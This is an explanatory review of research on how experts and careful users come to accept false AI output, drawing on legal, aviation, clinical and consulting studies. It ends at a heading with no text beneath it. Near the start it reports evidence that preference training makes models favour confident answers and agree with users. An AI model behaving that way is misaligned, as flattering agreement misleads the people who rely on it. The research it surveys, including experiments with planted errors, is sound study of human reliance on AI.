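# How careful, well-informed users are misled by false information from AI systems

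## What it means to be misled by an AI system, and how it is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and write in ordinary language. Some of what they write is false. A false statement that an AI system produces by error and presents as fact is called a hallucination. A system misleads its user when the user accepts a false output and acts on it, or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. This can happen even to users who know the subject or know a good deal about AI.

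In November 2024, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford University professor of communication and an expert on AI and misinformation, submitted a sworn declaration in a lawsuit over Minnesota's restrictions on election deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings or images of real people. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota found in *Kohls v. Ellison* that the declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. The errors came from GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), Hancock had written bullet points, with the word "cite" in brackets wherever he meant to add a reference later, and asked GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs. GPT-4o replaced the placeholders with invented sources, and he did not notice when he reviewed the draft. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts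 For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) adds that Hancock knew and agreed with the claims the citations were attached to, and had meant to cite an article of his own for one of them.

He could therefore have caught at least one of the false references from memory. Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent but still excluded the declaration. Courts still see such cases. In August 2026, a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded an expert whose report contained AI-invented citations to academic articles, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026).

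### Who counts as careful and well informed

Users count as careful and well-informed here if they have subject knowledge, training in the limits of AI, or both a reason to check and the time to do it. A user may have one of these without the others. An experienced radiologist may never have learned how a diagnostic model fails, for example, and a student who has never flown may know which instrument in a simulator to trust. Hancock had subject knowledge and, because he was under oath, a reason to check. Provinzino was particularly troubled that Hancock normally runs the citations in his academic articles through reference software but skipped that step for a document signed under penalty of perjury.

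Most participants in the research have none of these advantages. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and about half of the 22 listed this as a limitation. Results from such participants describe the general public and may also hold for physicians or programmers, but finding out requires experiments on those groups.

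### False outputs and the errors they cause

Hancock's references were an accidental error, because nobody wanted them to be false. Other accidental errors are more convincing, and so harder to spot, than they would be by chance, because of how developers train LLMs. Part of the training rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that raters often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that this kind of training can make models more inclined to agree with the user.

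A planted error is a false output that an attacker, an experimenter, or whoever controls the system inserts on purpose. Experimenters plant errors because they need to know exactly which answers are wrong, and they then use the results to draw conclusions about accidental errors. Those conclusions are reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble accidental ones. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 used a simulated AI system instead of a working one.

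The standard terms for users' errors come from work on cockpit automation, and Linda Skitka defines them in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A user makes an error of commission by acting on the system's false advice, either without checking it against other information or despite contrary information. A user makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Hancock made an error of commission. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the detection software left it unmarked makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are arguably harder to guard against, since there is no false statement on the screen to check.

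In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Either can occur without the other. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Overreliance therefore means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy on the case at hand warrants, whatever the user feels about the system.

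### From control rooms to cockpits and clinics

The problem predates LLMs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes factories and power plants where engineers automated the routine work and left a human operator to monitor it. The engineers installed an automatic controller because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect this to go badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Skills fade without practice, so a former expert who has to take over in an emergency may by then be a novice. And operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing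 what they are.

One of these arguments applies to LLMs with little change. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow and uses more factors than they can track, the person cannot verify each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A reader of a fluent AI-written paragraph is often in the same position.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the question in aviation in the 1990s and named the phenomenon automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information, including one's own correct judgment. In *Automation Bias*, first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as using automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking, and tested professional pilots of modern computerised aircraft in simulated flights. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000)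 reported that in simulations of this kind virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators were available.

An experiment in Skitka's report to NASA isolates the effect better, though its 80 participants were undergraduates. They flew a simplified simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told these participants that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so they had a reason to check the aid and a reliable way to do it. The aid failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that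 the instruments contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these six false recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Participants with the aid in that experiment did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. By subtraction, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The same tool can therefore raise a person's average and cause errors that the person would not have made alone. Participants estimated that the aid gave correct notice of about 81% of events, when the actual figure was 94%. They underestimated the aid and still followed it when it was wrong, which is a good reason to measure reliance by what people do.

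*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the wider literature on automation, concluded that both novices and experts can become complacent (monitor an automated system too loosely). It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome this complacency.

After the aviation work, researchers documented automation bias in clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk estimates or suggested diagnoses. Sánchez (2026) recounts this history in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Sánchez considers it plausible that LLMs make the bias more likely, because assured language can convey more confidence than the output warrants, but found no study that had tested this directly. Some researchers dispute whether deferring to a system that is usually right should be called a bias.

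### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. Researchers assemble cases with known answers, such as X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis or written patient histories. They give participants advice on each case, either from a real AI system or merely presented as if it were, and arrange for the advice to be wrong on some cases. Then they compare the decisions participants make with wrong advice to those made with correct advice or no advice.

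In a between-group design, participants are randomly assigned to receive different kinds of advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult unmodified LLM suggestions while working through six patient cases. The other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six. Because assignment was random, a difference in diagnostic accuracy larger than chance would produce must come from the errors. Participants also see the advice while still thinking about the case, much as they would at work.

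This design gives an average for each group, so it cannot identify which physicians changed their minds. If a participant who received false advice answers wrongly, we cannot know whether that person would have answered correctly alone. Both groups in this trial had the LLM, so the gap between them combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of any help good suggestions would have given. Separating the two would require a group working without AI. As Sánchez points out, the trial also could not show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

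A before-and-after design instead tracks each decision by having the participant answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Researchers can then identify every harmful reversal, which is a change from a correct first answer to a wrong second one. This has become the usual method, used in about 90% of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Only four studies showed the advice alongside the case from the start, and some of those used both methods.

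A weakness of this method is that writing down an answer before seeing the AI's can change how much users rely on the AI. People also propose this step as a safeguard, called deciding first, and it may protect users from anchoring, the influence of a value or answer seen first on a later judgment. Reliance in these experiments may therefore differ from reliance in an office where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. Some people also change their answers simply because they get a second look, so a careful study needs a group that reconsiders without any advice.

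Researchers can also compare the same people under different conditions, which removes differences in skill between groups. In one mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In another study, ten breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts, which allows a direct test for errors of omission on cancers the AI missed.

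An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Experimenters generally plant errors this often because, at a realistic rate, each participant would see too few to measure anything. The number of mistakes in such an experiment is therefore not an estimate of the number to expect in a hospital. It is less clear whether the experiments overstate or understate the chance that a given error gets through. Participants who see many errors may grow wary, whereas Bainbridge's operators stopped looking because the system had worked for so long.

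### Counting good and bad changes of mind

The most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed is final accuracy, which leaves out most of what a before-and-after experiment can show. Counting how often users agree with the AI or switch to its answer has the same problem, because neither count depends on whether the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that separate good changes of mind from bad ones.

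Each case has three facts to record: whether the user's first answer was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the final answer was right. That makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the user and the AI agreed from the outset, because when the advice merely confirms an answer there is no way to tell whom the user relied on. The remaining cases give two shares:

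- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 100%, and a user who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on each.

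Suppose a physician answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 cases. The physician's first answer is right in 70 cases, and the AI's answer is right in 80. When the two agree, the physician keeps the first answer.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
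| Total | | 100 | 80 |

The physician switches to the AI's correct answer in 15 of 24 cases, so RAIR is 62.5%. The physician keeps a correct diagnosis despite the AI's wrong answer in 9 of 14 cases, so RSR is about 64%. Accuracy rises from 70 to 80, but the physician also makes five harmful reversals, in which a correct first diagnosis is changed to a wrong one.

Very different behaviour can produce the same 80 correct cases. A physician who copied the AI every time would also get 80 right, but with an RAIR of 100%, an RSR of zero, and 14 harmful reversals instead of five. A physician who always told good advice from bad would get 94 right. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person using AI advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The physician in the table does not meet this standard, having only matched the AI.

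The pair also corrects a common measure of overreliance, the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the final answer was also wrong. In the example, that is 11 of 20, or 55%. But in six of those 11, the physician was already wrong before seeing any advice. The AI's advice led the physician to abandon a correct answer in only five. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this difference matters ethically, and it surely matters to anyone deciding whether to blame the tool.

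The researchers tried the measures on 200 crowd workers, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. These members of the general public mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong, and the advice did not improve their accuracy. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half, because RSR can only be computed from cases the AI gets wrong. Other researchers have since measured RAIR and RSR among physicians.

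Neither measure would have captured what happened to Hancock. He wrote claims that he believed, and GPT-4o returned them with false references attached, so it never contradicted a first answer of his. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this is typical of LLMs: people use them over many turns, the output is often partly right, and a user may accept one sentence and reject the next. They suggest tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version and whether users open the cited sources. For fluent and persuasive answers in particular, they propose controlled studies with planted errors that compare how often users rely on an output with how often it is correct, and track whether users check it.

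## How far expertise protects against false advice

Knowing a subject can protect a user from false advice in two ways. A knowledgeable user is more likely to have reached the right answer alone, and may also be less willing to give it up when the AI disagrees. RSR, the share of right first answers that a user keeps against wrong advice, measures only the willingness to hold on. If we set aside the uncommon cases in which someone starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right, the two combine by multiplication:

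accuracy under false advice ≈ accuracy alone on the same cases × RSR

An expert who would get 80% of cases right alone, and who keeps three quarters of those right answers after seeing false AI advice, ends up with 60% right. A novice who starts at 40% and keeps the same share ends up with 30%. The expert's final accuracy is twice as high, but both abandon a quarter of their right answers. Testing whether experts resist false advice better therefore requires knowing what participants would have answered without it, which several of the best-known experiments leave out.

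### Early results from clinicians

Studies from before LLMs came into wide use suggested that seniority offers limited protection against false advice. Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced clinicians, as Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) note in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate, and attributed it to either an AI system or a human colleague. Physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject the inaccurate advice, whichever source it was attributed to, and those with less expertise in the task were particularly inclined to agree with it. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to go along with advice. Gaube and colleagues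 suggest anchoring as one explanation, because physicians who have been given a diagnosis may look for features that fit it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps determine the next step in care. A simulated AI gave them wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

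Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers of mammograms performed almost equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. More experienced readers also followed the AI less when it suggested too high a category. On the study's measure of this bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

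The very experienced readers were 37 percentage points less accurate on the 12 mammograms where the AI was wrong than on the 28 where it was right, but the experiment does not show how much of that gap false advice caused. Dratsch and colleagues reported no readings without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy on the 28 mammograms, and the other 12 may have been harder to begin with. The very experienced group also had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The results show fairly convincingly that experience does not make radiologists immune to false advice. They do not show whether the experienced readers were better at holding on to a right answer or just had more right answers.

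### What happens to a right diagnosis

A Swedish experiment on ear infections does make it possible to separate the two. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care physicians. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected, or had fluid behind it without acute infection. They then went through the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system but that one of the researchers had made up. These probabilities pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong one for three.

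The AI raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%. The results for the three photographs with planted errors were as follows. The last column is an estimate based on a rounded index that the researchers report for each group.

| Clinical experience | Right without AI | Right with false advice | Right diagnoses abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
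| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

Hedman and colleagues are generous in concluding that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. Their index of automation bias divides the number of correct diagnoses that participants abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept. For the whole sample, this is 174 divided by 148, or about 1.2. The most experienced group scored 0.9, and a score below 1 counts as not being misled on balance. But a score of 0.9 still means that the group abandoned nearly half of its correct diagnoses. Its accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 percentage points, more than that of any of the other three groups.

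Experience helped, mostly because experienced physicians were more likely to know the right diagnosis already. The most experienced physicians started at 56% correct and the students at 35%. With false advice, those figures fell to 36% and 17%. If the physicians had abandoned right diagnoses at the students' rate, they would still have kept more than half of their 19-point lead. The rest came from abandoning right diagnoses somewhat less often.

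The AI's advice did not cause every change from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Participants also changed about 9% of their right diagnoses to wrong ones when the AI agreed with them, presumably because they were unsure and judged the photograph differently the second time. Such changes are probably more common on difficult images, and participants found these three difficult, but this is unlikely to explain a rate of 54%. A more serious limitation is that the finding depends on only three photographs, and a different three might have given quite different results.

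Experts fared better in a study of radiographers, who take X-rays and in some cases also report on them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students and gave each three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21. Participants first decided whether there was anything abnormal, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's verdict with a percentage for its confidence. The AI was a real model, so its errors were accidental, which is unusual in this kind of research. It had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, which came from an Australian hospital, and on one it was 99.3% confident in the wrong answer.

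When the AI was wrong, the radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. The students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%. After the AI's verdict, radiographers said it had changed their mind in 19.3% of responses, and students in 32.7%. Although the radiographers were harder to sway, they gained slightly more than the students when the AI was right (14.7 points against 13.0).

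If expertise protects against false advice, experts should accept good advice and reject more of the bad, as they did here. But the study is small. The radiographers' figure after false verdicts is based on 39 decisions, and the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant. Many participants also read the X-rays on their phones.

A study of autism diagnosis found an even larger contrast, but it deserves much less weight. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four children's records each. For two of the four, software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 66.67% of the time and trainees were never right. The percentages imply that this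 compares about six decisions by trained clinicians with about four by trainees. The trained clinicians also did worse when the software was right (56.25%) than when it was wrong, which is a good sign that the numbers are mostly noise.

### Experts who ignore the advice

A high RSR can also come from hardly listening to the AI. This seems to have happened with the 223 dermatologists Küper and colleagues recruited. The dermatologists, who had an average of 15.5 years in the field, rated 24 images of skin lesions on a sliding scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After rating each image, they saw the AI's rating and could change their own. Küper and colleagues told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and made its ratings wrong on five of the 24 images so that this was roughly true.

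When a dermatologist was right and the AI wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 85.6%. When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI right, the dermatologist switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, an RAIR of 10%. A person who never looked at the AI's answer would have an RSR of 100% and an RAIR of zero, and the dermatologists were not far from that. Their high RSR is therefore weak evidence that expertise helped them recognize false advice.

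They changed a correct answer to a wrong one 82 times and passed up 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, but copying the AI on every image would have given them 79%.

The dermatologists also showed little ability to tell right advice from wrong. When the AI contradicted them, they gave up right answers 14% of the time and wrong answers only 10% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, which counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist could lose a right answer by drifting towards the middle, but one who started on the wrong side had to cross the middle to gain a right answer. Measured by how far they moved the slider, the dermatologists followed right advice only very slightly more than wrong advice.

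More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Without AI, those with more than five years in dermatology were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for those with five years or less. Years of practice, a convenient measure of expertise, seem to have brought a little more independence from the AI but hardly any more skill.

Users who adjust how much they listen to the AI in general may well face this trade-off between protection and benefit, but users who can judge the individual case should be able to escape it, as the radiographers may have done. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of AI support for spotting collapsed lungs, makes the plausible argument that gain and risk fall on the same people. It cites one experiment in which AI helped the most junior readers most, and the finding by Dratsch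 and colleagues that inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead. But its own results complicate this argument, because emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. So does the ear study, in which the AI raised overall accuracy nearly as much among the most experienced physicians (11 points) as among the least experienced (12 points).

### Physicians who had studied how AI fails

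A course on how LLMs fail might protect physicians against false advice where clinical experience does not. One trial that Sánchez reviews is relevant because its 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), which later appeared in NEJM AI.

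The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Along with conventional resources, they could choose to look at diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% looked at them, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians. For one of the two groups, the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

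Three physicians who did not know which group each participant belonged to then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

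These averages probably understate the effect of a single false suggestion. If they cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians may not have looked at the suggestions, so the effect on those who did could be even larger.

Because every physician in the trial had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. The 14-point loss could mean that the training did nothing, or that it cut a 28-point loss in half. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups false suggestions. The result does show that 20 hours of training does not make physicians safe from subtle errors. It does not show whether the errors did damage because they came from an AI, since bad information from any source might have done the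 same. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a separate trial of a safeguard for AI-trained physicians.

### Accepting or rejecting a finished recommendation

Professionals often receive a finished recommendation and only have to approve or reject it, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had to write their own diagnosis. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, studied this situation with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that an LLM had written, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong.

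Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and about 84% of the correct ones, so their choices were far from random. Overall, they accepted about two thirds of the recommendations of a system that was right less than half of the time. They did so even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the real acceptance rate may have been slightly higher.

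Even before learning whether a recommendation was correct, participants trusted the wrong ones less, rating them about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. But in many cases, their doubt wasn't enough to make them click "reject". Someone with a vague doubt and no diagnosis of their own has little to replace the AI's diagnosis with.

The study is best read as evidence about health professionals checking recommendations at the edge of their own field, which is probably a common situation, and not about experts in diagnosis. Nurses assess and monitor patients, but diagnosis is mostly the physician's job, and Choudhury and colleagues say they did not set out to test diagnostic competence. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently verified their credentials. Because they gave no answer before seeing the AI's, we can't know how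 many of the 374 acceptances replaced a correct judgment.

### Consultants with a misleading analysis

In the best-known experiment outside medicine, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so the experiment is a poor guide to which tasks current models get wrong, but it is more useful as evidence of how skilled people behave when a model makes a mistake.

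The title refers to the uneven line between what AI does well and what it does badly. Tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of this line. About half of the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at. Graders rated the work of those with AI roughly 30% higher. The other 373 advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 came to the wrong conclusion when given the same material and the instructions.

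Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4. Only 60% were right in a third group, which received GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it effectively. Because the researchers assigned consultants to the groups at random and included one without AI, the drop is a cleaner measure of harm than the one in the mammography experiment. The task was much like the consultants' daily work, and they had a reason to be careful because their performance could affect their bonuses.

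The third group's result is a reason to doubt that familiarity with a tool protects its users. The overview taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, which may have encouraged them to rely on it. But the gap between the two AI groups is only suggestive, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The third group also finished fastest, in about 26 minutes on average, compared with 31 for consultants with GPT-4 alone and 38 for those without AI. They may have finished sooner because they spent less time on the interview notes, though the timings alone can't prove it.

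Consultants with shorter tenure at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right. This figure averages all three groups, including the one without AI, so it shows that experience helped with the task but not whether it made consultants any harder to mislead.

AI also made the wrong answers look better. Graders who did not know the right brand scored the recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. They gave higher scores to recommendations written with GPT-4, even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand. A consultant who reread one of these wrong recommendations would have found it well argued.

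Other experiments that Dell'Acqua and colleagues discuss had conflicting results about which users fare worst. In Choi and Schwarcz's 2024 study of law school examinations, AI greatly helped the weakest students, while the performance of stronger students declined. Otis and colleagues found the reverse among small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya. High performers benefited from AI-generated advice, while low performers tended to do worse when they followed it. Neither study planted errors, so both provide less evidence about false advice in particular. But they suggest that AI can favor either more or less skilled users, depending on whether they need skill to do the task or to judge the advice.

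### Why the results differ

The share of right answers that people gave up for wrong ones ranges from 14% among the dermatologists to 54% in the ear study. Some of this gap probably reflects the design of the studies rather than the participants. The dermatologists' first answer stayed on the screen as a slider position, and they could keep it by doing nothing. The physicians and students in the ear study had to diagnose every photograph again, in a different order, with the AI's probabilities in front of them, so they kept a right answer only if they reached it a second time. The radiologists in the mammography experiment and the physicians in Pakistan never had to commit to their own answer before the AI's suggestion was available.

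How well expertise protects people also depends on whether the AI fails on cases that they find hard. In the ear study, participants without AI were right on 41% of the photographs that later came with false advice and 67% of the others. For the dermatologists, the figures were 51% and 67%. The radiographers and students, by contrast, averaged 62% on the examinations that the AI got wrong and 49% on those it got right, which may be a large part of why the radiographers resisted false advice so well. Expertise helps most when the AI's mistakes are on cases that experts find easy, and there is no guarantee that they will be.

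The experiments show no clear sign that people become more sceptical of an AI that is wrong more often. The AI was wrong on 14% of the cases in the ear study, 21% in the dermatology study and 52% in the nurse study, yet the dermatologists resisted most. A high error rate can only make people wary if they notice it. Küper and colleagues told their participants how accurate the AI was, and the nurses got feedback after every case. The participants in the ear study got neither. The radiographers and students seem to have noticed something on their own, since their average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale over only three examinations.

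How plausible an error is probably matters more than how often errors occur. The dermatologists saw a position on a scale, which gave them no reason to change their minds beyond the AI's general record. The physicians in Pakistan read suggestions with errors that the researchers had designed to be subtle. The consultants faced the most misleading error, because GPT-4's mistake agreed with the most obvious evidence, and checking the recommendation against the spreadsheet would probably have reassured them. Expertise helps people notice a false answer when it conflicts with something they already know or see, but not when it fits the visible facts. None of these studies directly compared subtle errors with crude ones, so this is an inference from very different tasks.

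The last difference is how much trust the AI had earned before it failed. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and the radiologists had no reason to expect the 12 errors that followed. The nurse study opened with four correct recommendations, and participants who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next one more. The dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. None of these experiments varied the opening run of correct advice, so we don't know how much of the radiologists' deference came from those first ten mammograms. In ordinary work with a good system, the run of correct answers before the first serious error is likely to be much longer than ten.

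## When deferring to an AI system is reasonable, and how errors still get through

A user who has seen an AI system give many right answers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be right too, and it is sensible to follow an adviser whose record is better than one's own. But anyone who does so will sometimes follow false advice, so some of the errors in the experiments may result from a sensible policy rather than from inattention.

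### What full deference gains and loses

Suppose an expert and an AI both answer a yes-or-no question. The expert is right with probability h and the AI with probability a. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on cases that the expert gets wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The AI is the one who is right with probability a(1 − h), and the expert with probability h(1 − a). When they disagree, then, the chance that the AI is right is:

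a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the expert 80%, this comes to 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%. Over 1,000 cases, the outcomes look like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 760 | 40 |
| Expert wrong | 190 | 10 |

An expert who always sides with the AI gains 190 right answers and loses 40, which raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. But on the 50 cases where the AI is wrong, the expert's accuracy falls from 80% to zero. Experiments with planted errors concentrate on such cases, so accuracy can fall sharply in them even if deferring to the AI improves it overall.

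The same result is easier to see in odds. The AI's odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the expert's are 4 to 1, and dividing the first by the second gives 4.75 to 1, or about 83%. If their errors are independent, the more accurate of the two is always more likely to be right when they disagree. Deferring to the AI reduces expected damage as long as the average lost answer does less than 4.75 times the damage that the average gained answer prevents. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) estimates from radiologists' recommendations that they treated a missed finding as about three times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, deferring would reduce expected damage even if every lost answer were a missed finding and every gained answer only avoided a false alarm.

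### Correlated errors and evidence about the case

The expert's and the AI's errors are rarely independent, because a blurred image is hard for both. This correlation doesn't change the net gain from deferring, which is always a − h, or 150 more correct answers per 1,000 here, because cases that both get wrong don't affect the comparison. It does change how often the AI is right when the two disagree and how often both are wrong when they agree. If both are wrong on 30 cases instead of 10, the AI is right in 170 of the 190 disagreements, or 89%. Agreement becomes less reassuring, however, because both are wrong in 30 of the 810 cases on which they agree (3.7%), compared with 10 of 770 (1.3%) under independence, and nothing alerts the expert to these errors.

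The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues provide a rough check on the formula. Alone, they were right about 64% of the time and the AI 79% of the time, so the formula predicts that the AI would be right in 68% of disagreements. It was right in 1,384 of 1,953, or 71%. A somewhat higher figure is expected because the AI tended to fail on images that the dermatologists also found hard.

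Average accuracy is a poor guide when the expert knows something about the case at hand. An expert who is right 80% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time when a laboratory result settles the question. When the two disagree on such cases, the AI is right only 16% of the time, and the expert should keep their own answer. The AI's accuracy also varies. If it drops to 60% on some unusual type of case, the AI will be right in only 27% of disagreements with an expert who is still right 80% of the time. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* similarly advises physicians to treat the AI like a colleague with slightly different expertise, and to weigh its opinion by its track record and its confidence on the specific case.

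This is good advice, but it is hard to follow. The expert's confidence has to be accurate, since a person who feels 99% sure but is right 80% of the time will reject advice they should have followed. The expert also needs to know where the AI fails. The consultants who chose the wrong brand on GPT-4's advice had no way of knowing that it would fail on this task, which looked like their others.

### When checking pays

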